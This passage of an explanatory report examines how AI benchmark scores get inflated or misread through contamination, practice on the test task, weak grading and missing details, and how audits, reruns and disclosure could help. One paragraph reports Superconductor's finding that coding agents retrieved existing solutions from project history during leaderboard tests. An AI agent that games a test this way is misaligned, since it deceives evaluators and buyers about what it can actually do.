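The largest drop in accuracy was about 8%. Nearly all the models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. The GPT, Claude and Gemini models did about as well on the new problems as on the old ones. Several lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard did substantially worse on the new problems, so the inflation was uneven and helped some of the leading models.

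But even the models with inflated scores could do the mathematics. Phi-2 scored 6% lower on the new problems but still solved over half of them, about as many as Llama 2 70B, a model more than 25 times its size. Someone who had concluded from the old score that Phi-2 was very good for a small model would have been right.

There are two likely reasons why the strongest models' scores did not drop. Their developers may have been more careful with the training data, or the models may have been good enough to solve the problems whether or not the training data included them. Zhang, Da and colleagues lean towards the second, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

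The grading could also have understated some models' ability. The software took the last number in each response as the answer, so it marked some correct answers wrong because of their format. Extracting these answers by hand for a sample of models did not change the main findings. The standard limit on output length had cut some models off in the middle of their reasoning, so the researchers raised it from 256 tokens to 1,000.

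The models tested in GSM1k are now more than two years old. A newer audit, *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026), used reworded questions to check public models on standard benchmarks and found unequal contamination in only 3 of 188 model-benchmark pairs. In tests on models with a known amount of contamination, the method recovered that amount, so it can detect contamination.

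This is the best recent evidence for Hardt's side, but it has two weaknesses. The audit cannot detect contamination that affects all models equally, so it supports the rankings but not the scores. Rewording may also be a weaker check than GSM1k's new problems. A model trained on reworded questions, as Soofi S was, might do well on other rewordings of the same questions.

Unequal contamination can reverse a ranking. *CoEval* (2026) trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to memorise 200 public science questions. It scored 100% on them, ahead of OpenAI's much more capable GPT-4o mini at 84.5%. On 100 fresh questions, the small model scored 74% and GPT-4o mini 81%.

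With only 100 fresh questions, the 7-point gap has a standard error of about 6 points, so it doesn't establish which model is better at this kind of question. But the 15.5-point lead disappeared, and that change is too large to be luck. More surprisingly, memorising the 200 questions seems to have taught the small model something useful about answering others like them, since it had scored only 53% on the fresh questions before this training.

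### Practice for the test

A developer can raise a benchmark score without any leak by training a model on the same type of task. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task and don't consider it cheating. They compare it to training at altitude before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. Altitude training left runners better prepared for the thin air, and the organisers did not ban it.

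The study compared base models, which have not yet had training to follow instructions. It covered 56 of them and separated those trained before November 2023 from those trained later, using the equation

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + error.

Here C is the computing power used in training, c is the point where models begin to do better than guessing, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead over older models trained with the same computing power. The researchers then gave all the models the same extra training, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K, and measured the lead again.

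| | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models' lead when tested directly | 7.3 points | 19.1 points |
| Newer models' lead after equal practice | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Gain when only the older models practise | 8.6 points | 22.3 points |

The remaining half-point leads were not statistically significant. Practice alone gave older models gains about as large as the newer models' original lead, which suggests the newer models were ahead mainly because they had already practised.

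Memorised questions are a less likely explanation. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant lead when the software checked which answer the model gave the highest probability. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. This suggests they had become better at multiple choice, but did not necessarily have more knowledge.

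Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2 and Pythia before the extra training, but afterwards no family was ahead at the same computing power, which is a problem for the view that rankings survive. Pythia had done no better than guessing before the training, so its scores had shown almost none of its ability. Which ranking is right depends on the buyer. A company that uses a model as it comes should care about the ranking before the extra training, while one that plans to train the model on its own data should pay more attention to the ranking afterwards.

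Equal practice also makes benchmarks agree. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. This is the number of pairs of models that two benchmarks put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2.

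The average τ was 0.52 when the models took the tests directly and 0.76 after equal practice. This means two benchmarks ranked about 76% of model pairs in the same order before practice and 88% after, compared with 50% for random rankings. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how well the result applies to the largest models. Outsiders also can't easily repeat the method on a model whose developer doesn't let them train it.

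In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt writes that unequal preparation threatens the rankings of language models, so he does not claim that the stability of the ImageNet era still holds. Rankings that combine many tasks have another weakness, because adding weak models can change the order of the best ones, much as supplier C affected the tender it could not win.

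### Code that passes the tests but that maintainers would reject

A forecast based on a score can be badly wrong even when the score is accurate and the ranking is right. In March 2026, METR published a study of what SWE-bench Verified scores mean for real programming work. METR recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 software projects. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts. The four reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The benchmark's automatic tests had passed 265 of the changes and failed 31.

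The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing changes, after an adjustment for their own strictness. To measure that strictness, METR had them review 47 of the original human fixes that the projects had accepted years before, and they accepted only 68%. METR divides each AI acceptance rate by 68%, so 34% becomes 50%. Without the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected between half and two-thirds of the passing changes.

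The adjustment is uncertain because it rests on 47 human fixes, which give a 95% interval of about 55% to 81% around the 68% figure. An AI acceptance rate of 34% could therefore adjust to anything from 42% to 62%. METR's error ranges don't include this uncertainty.

On average, the automatic scores were 24 points higher than the maintainers' adjusted acceptance rates. Some rejected changes did not fix the problem or broke other code, and the tests should have caught these. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards, which the tests were not meant to check. The gap does not have to come from inflation, because a model could get the same score on fresh tasks and still write code that maintainers would reject.

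A higher score did not always mean much more usable code. In the study, Claude Opus 4 had 60 passing changes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 51, but the maintainers would have accepted hardly any more of Opus 4's work. Many of its extra passing changes were poorly written. GPT-5 also wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Anthropic models, so a buyer who cared about quality might have ranked the models differently.

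METR warns against reading too much into the result. The models got one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after review. Better prompting might fix many of the problems, so METR does not claim the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The study covers 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and one set of agent software. Its newest model is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is well behind the models of late 2026. The maintainers also worked without some of their usual automatic checks, although METR made the review easier by asking them to overlook missing tests.

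METR also found that acceptance by maintainers was improving 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic scores. That result is weak, because the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when only models that had been the best at their release were included.

The maintainers found that the tests had rejected acceptable code on only 1 of the 27 tasks the maintainers checked. This seems to conflict with the audits that found many overly strict tests in SWE-bench Verified, but with so few tasks, the true rate could be as high as 19%. A maintainer may also reject a working fix for its style, so the two methods measure different things.

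### Large leads, small leads and trends

A big lead on one benchmark usually means something on another. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) compares 34 leading models on SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond, mostly using developers' own scores. The correlation is 0.72, and the best-fitting line is

GPQA score = 0.513 × SWE-bench score + 46.4.

A model with 70% on SWE-bench should therefore get about 82% on GPQA, but the 95% prediction interval extends 16 points either way. If the errors around the line are independent and normally distributed, with the reported standard deviation of 8.2 points, a model that is 30 points ahead on SWE-bench has about a 91% chance of also being ahead on GPQA. The chance falls to 67% with a 10-point lead and 54% with a 2-point lead. Much of this uncertainty probably reflects real differences between programming and science, so a narrow lead would be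 a poor guide to performance on other tasks even if every score were correct.

The conclusion that models have improved over the long run still holds if inflation is small compared with the rise in scores. Suppose the best score on a test goes from 30% to 90% while inflation grows from nothing to 8 points. The true rise is 52 points instead of 60, so the direction is the same. Conclusions about the speed of progress are less reliable. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave all models equal practice, the apparent progress since November 2023 in what models achieve with a given amount of computing power shrank about sixfold. Their study doesn't cover the much larger gains made after it, such as those on FrontierMath Tier 4, which are far too big to come from practice at answering multiple-choice questions.

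Unlike a ranking, a pass mark gives wrong results even when scores are inflated equally for all models. If every model had trained on the 40 leaked questions and answered them all correctly, the ranking on the 200-question test would still be correct, and a buyer who picked the top model would get the best one. But a model would need a true score of only 56.25% to meet a 65% minimum, since 0.8 × 56.25% + 20% = 65%. A buyer who accepted any model above the minimum could therefore end up with one that should have failed by almost 9 points.

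## What can developers, publishers and readers do to stop a bad score?

A pass mark works only if the scores are accurate, and a wrong score is easiest to fix before anyone has copied it. Developers can screen their training data and test their models on private questions. Once a score is public, other people can check it only if they know how the developer produced it. Readers who see only the number can often find this out with some work.

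### Screening the training data

Comparing the test questions with the training data, as the Soofi consortium now does, is safer than trusting a dataset's label. The simplest way is to list every run of, say, 13 words in the test questions and search the training data for them. This takes little computation because a computer needs to read the training data only once, but it misses reworded questions.

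A stronger check uses a language model to turn each training text and test question into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the developer can pick out the training texts closest to each test question and have a person or another model compare them with the question. Running trillions of words through a model takes a lot of computing power, but a developer could begin with collections of questions and answers, where leaks seem most likely. If the check wrongly removes one text in 10,000, the model will hardly be worse.

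There is some evidence that comparing content finds the right questions. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that compared models' results on the programming tests HumanEval and MBPP with the models' training data. Performance differed by 32% to 62.5% between the problems most similar to the training data and those least similar. Part of this gap may exist because common problems are also easier, so a developer can't use it to predict how far a score would fall after screening. Outsiders also usually can't check whether the developer screened the data at all.

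### Held-out tests and their limits

A held-out test protects against leaks that screening misses. GSM1k exposed some of these leaks when several model families did worse on its new mathematics problems than on the public problems it imitates. But a private test needs many questions to detect moderate inflation. Suppose a model scores 68% on a leaky 200-question test and its true score is 60%. If the private test also has 200 questions, the expected gap between the two scores is 8 points, with a standard error of about 4.8 points, so the difference would be statistically significant only about 4 times in 10. If both tests had 1,000 questions, it would be significant about 96% of the time.

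Test questions also become less private with use. To test a model that runs only on its developer's computers, the tester has to send the questions there. A contract can forbid the developer from keeping them, but the tester can't easily confirm that the developer complied. Using new questions is safest, but writing them costs money.

The main objection to private tests is that outsiders cannot look for mistakes in them. Epoch AI, for example, eventually corrected or removed 42% of FrontierMath's original problems. The people who fund or run a private test may also have an interest in the result, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath and Ellamind with Soofi S.

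Whoever writes a private test can answer part of this objection by publishing everything except the questions in use: how people wrote and checked them, the scoring software, a few examples, and who has access. They can also publish a checksum, a short code that is computed from the file of questions and changes if anyone edits it. When the questions are no longer in use, they release them, and anyone can look for faults and use the checksum to confirm that these are the questions the models answered. This would have revealed FrontierMath's errors late, but it would have let more people find them.

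### Publishing every version tried

Singh and colleagues wanted Chatbot Arena to publish the score of every version a developer tests. This would let readers estimate how much of the best score is luck. Suppose ten versions of a model average 60% on the 200-question test, and the best gets 66%. Their scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, and each has a standard error of 3.5. If the errors are independent, real differences between the versions account for (4² − 3.5²)/4², or about 23%, of the variance. The best estimate of the winner's true score is then

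60 + 0.23 × (66 − 60) ≈ 61.4%.

The estimate is rough because ten scores don't measure the spread precisely. The correction should also be smaller when versions answer the same questions, because their scores share some of the same random error. But a reader who sees only the 66% can't make any correction.

Developers have an understandable reason to object, since the scores would reveal unfinished products to competitors. Retesting only the winner would keep the other versions secret and require only one more test. Developers could also preregister, announcing before testing which version, benchmark and setup will count. This is rare at best in AI testing. Evaluation Cards, the tool built by Reuel and colleagues, has a field for a link to such a plan, and it is empty for all 635 benchmarks.

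### Keeping the details attached to the score

Every Eval Ever, the shared database, gives each test run a record and an identification number. A record can hold the model's exact name, the company that hosted it, the test software and its version, the settings, the number of questions and the uncertainty. It can also link to a file with every question and answer, and include that file's checksum. Batzner and colleagues wrote programs that convert the output of three widely used testing tools into this format, so a tester who uses one of them has little extra work.

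These details can prevent mistakes that readers couldn't spot from the score alone. For example, perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Batzner and colleagues give two values for Llama-2-7B on the same text, 5.47 and 8.79. Both are correct and come from the same total loss, but one program divides it by the number of tokens and the other by the number of words. Someone who compared one model's 5.47 with another's 8.79 might see a large difference where none exists.

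The database accepts incomplete records, because otherwise it would have to leave out most published results. As a result, many of its records are not much more informative than the tables they came from. The figures below give the share of records that include each detail, averaged over the 31 reporting formats the database draws on.

| Detail | Average share of records |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
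| Link to the benchmark's source | 96% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty | 30% |
| Company hosting the model | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum length of an answer | 23% |

Evaluation Cards puts such records in a form people can read. It replaces a claim such as "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" with a path from the MATH family of tests, through Artificial Analysis and MATH-500, to accuracy on the "advanced-math" section. Readers can then see that the 0.994 comes from one part of one version of the test.

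When information is missing or conflicting, the tool shows researchers which settings are missing, and shows officials and other readers a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Reuel and colleagues collect most of the information automatically because developers rarely filled in earlier forms and checklists. The tool gives no grades and enforces nothing, so the only consequence for a developer that omits the settings is that readers can see they are missing.

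One interviewee called the time the tool saved "huge". A systematic study of how people use it is still to come, so there is no evidence yet that it changes anyone's decision. A better display also cannot show settings that nobody recorded.

### "No leaderboard without an audit trail"

Ganhotra, who also worked on Every Eval Ever, proposes a stricter rule for benchmarks, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail should explain how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the authors did about leaks and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard should also give a separate score for that part. For the model with the leaked questions, it would show 68% on all 200 questions and 60% on the 160 that did not leak.

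A second score of this kind would have been useful for SWE-Bench Pro, where the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

Ganhotra would apply the same standard to companies' internal benchmarks. In April 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 had scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It said nothing about what the benchmark contains or how anyone had checked it, and gave no scores for other companies' models. The result may be accurate, but nobody outside OpenAI can check it. OpenAI could keep the tasks private and still publish most of an audit trail.

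Revising a benchmark mainly takes people's time. The engineers who revised SWE-Bench Pro spent 404 hours on a benchmark that originally had 731 tasks, or about 33 minutes per task. AI could do some of this work. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that looks for gaps in the instructions, hidden software requirements and weak grading. Such an agent will make mistakes, as the two AI models in Aggarwal and Hu's study did, so a person should check at least a sample of its results.

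An audit should also examine what the models did during the test. Superconductor's *preventing agent cheating* reports that coding agents were retrieving solutions in tests for the vendor's own leaderboard. After Superconductor locked the project history and corrected the affected runs, Composer 2.5 fell from 8th place to 16th. GPT-5.4 running in Codex, which had no such runs even before the lock, now shares first place. The leaderboard helps promote Superconductor's business, but the company has no obvious reason to invent an embarrassing fault in its own test.

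### Reruns, error ranges and labels

Independent reruns catch copying mistakes, unusual setups and some unintended faults. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks and compared the answers with the official records of HELM, a widely used testing tool. On one benchmark, the official record for the model Pythia contained only empty answers, all scored as zero, while the rerun produced real answers and a low score. On another, the two runs selected different examples even though they followed the same recipe. The researchers could not explain every remaining difference.

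Cost is a fair objection to reruns, but it depends heavily on the kind of test. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating about 230,000 results would cost between $4,000 and $370,000. The high figure is about $1.60 per result, but that is for 1,000 short questions with answers of about 20 tokens. Models that reason at length write far more. Agentic tests are also much more expensive. Six runs of CocoaBench, a 2026 benchmark for AI agents, cost between $111 and $342 each.

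A leaderboard operator can check a random sample of entries instead of rerunning them all. Suppose a fifth of a developer's entries are badly wrong. If the operator reruns ten at random, the chance of finding at least one bad entry is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. That would cost $16 at $1.60 each, and perhaps $2,000 for agentic tests like CocoaBench. Random checks also give developers a reason to report every score carefully, since any entry could be picked. But reruns don't detect leaked questions or a wrong answer key.

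Error ranges are easy to add for right-or-wrong questions, because a leaderboard operator can calculate them from the score and the number of questions. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, already lists a standard error beside each score. Operators could also give the same rank to models whose scores are too close to separate, since many readers may ignore error ranges but a shared first place is harder to overlook.

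Every Eval Ever has a plan for withdrawn results, modelled on scientific retractions. Nobody may edit or delete a record once the database has accepted it. The maintainers mark a faulty record as retracted and give a reason, and a corrected record links to the one it replaces. If two parties disagree about a result that may be valid, the maintainers mark it as disputed and keep it. Keeping these records preserves the evidence for anyone who used the old number. By mid-2026 no dispute had arisen, so the plan was untested.

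Labels that software can read are much more useful than a notice on a web page, because a website that copies the score could update its own label automatically. The research tool Consensus cited far fewer retracted papers once it had such data. But somebody has to supply the label first. Evaluation Cards has a field for whether a benchmark is still in use, deprecated or replaced, but that field is also empty for every benchmark.

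### What the law requires

Since 2 July 2026, Regulation (EU) 2024/3005 has required firms that sell environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings to get authorisation from the European Securities and Markets Authority, or approval by another route if they are based outside the EU. They must publish their methods, data sources and limitations, and manage conflicts of interest. A firm that combines the three ratings into one number must disclose the weights. Fines can reach 10% of annual turnover.

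The regulation does not require ratings to be right. It sets no common method, and the authorities may not interfere with a rating's content. Disclosing the weights won't resolve much of the disagreement between rating firms, since differences in weights explained only 6% of it. Disclosure alone would probably not have prevented the mistake of 2019 either, because Sustainalytics had explained its new scale in advance. Disclosure might have more effect on professional investors, who have time to read about methods.

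Rating firms must also let a company point out factual errors before they issue its first rating. This should catch some wrong data, but it also gives companies a chance to argue for a better rating. Cornaggia and Cornaggia suspect that companies already did this with Sustainalytics.

In the United States, Illinois enacted an AI safety law on 6 July 2026 that requires yearly independent audits of AI developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that this requirement goes further than the earlier California and New York laws on the safety of large AI developers. New York initially passed a similar requirement but dropped it after months of negotiations in which the industry had heavy influence, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026).

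The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires auditors to be independent of the developers they audit. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, and the developer must publish the audit report within 30 days, although it may redact trade secrets and security matters. Most of the tests behind published AI scores have no such protections.

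However, these audits check whether a developer has followed its own plan for preventing catastrophes and met the act's reporting duties. The section they cover doesn't mention benchmark scores, but it requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, so the audits might cover a test of whether a model could help build a biological weapon. The section also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are made reasonably and in good faith. An inflated programming score in a launch post would normally fall outside these rules.

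The White House accord is voluntary. It sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, although the six companies promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies' other dated commitments concern safety teams, technical controls and a board review, and none mentions benchmark scores.

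| Rule | Who is covered | What it checks or requires | Does it cover AI benchmark scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU regulation | Firms that sell ESG ratings | Disclosure of methods, conflicts of interest | No |
| Illinois act, audits from 2028 | AI developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue that train the largest models | Compliance with safety plans and reporting duties | Not by name; results of catastrophic-risk tests may come under review |
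| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | An external audit of model safety, with few details so far | Not in the dated commitments |

In AI, the makers of leaderboards and indexes are the closest equivalents of ESG rating firms, and neither American audit covers them. A similar law could require them to disclose how they weight scores, who pays them and which scores they measured themselves. Some already disclose much of this voluntarily.

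### Tracing one score in six steps

Until such rules exist, readers have to check scores themselves. They can practise on the 45.1% that Batzner and colleagues list for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on CocoaBench.

1. Find the exact model version. The entry says "GPT-5.4", without a date or reasoning setting. OpenAI also sells smaller models called GPT-5.4 mini and nano, so anyone who shortens the name further could mislead a buyer.

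2. Find the benchmark version. The entry gives no version number, but the paper it cites, by Hao, Zhang and colleagues, dates from 2026. All six listed scores correspond to a whole number of correct tasks out of 153, so the test probably had 153 tasks and GPT-5.4 completed 69. If a later version has a different number of tasks, its scores may not be comparable.

3. Find out who measured the score. Every Eval Ever took it from a results file published by CocoaBench. The benchmark's makers therefore seem to be the source, and OpenAI does not. The database's copy is not a second measurement.

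4. Look up the setup. GPT-5.4 scored 45.1% in OpenAI's Codex software and also in another program, OpenClaw, but only 36.6% in Cocoa Agent. The entry doesn't say how many attempts the model got at each task.

5. Work out the error range if nobody gives one. For 69 correct tasks out of 153, the standard error is about 4 points and the 95% interval runs from about 37% to 53%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 34.0% in OpenClaw, 11.1 points behind GPT-5.4 in the same software. If the two results are independent, the interval for that gap runs from about 0 to 22 points, so GPT-5.4 is probably better at these tasks, but the size of its lead is very uncertain.

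6. Search for later corrections. The places to look are the benchmark's own website, its list of changes and the database record, which might carry a retraction or a link to a newer result. The absence of a warning is only weak reassurance, since hardly anyone fills in these labels yet.

After these steps, a careful writer could report that GPT-5.4, running in Codex, completed 45.1% of CocoaBench's tasks, plus or minus about 8 points, in results published by the benchmark's makers. The model's reasoning setting and the number of attempts are still missing, and a buyer who needs them would have to ask the makers.
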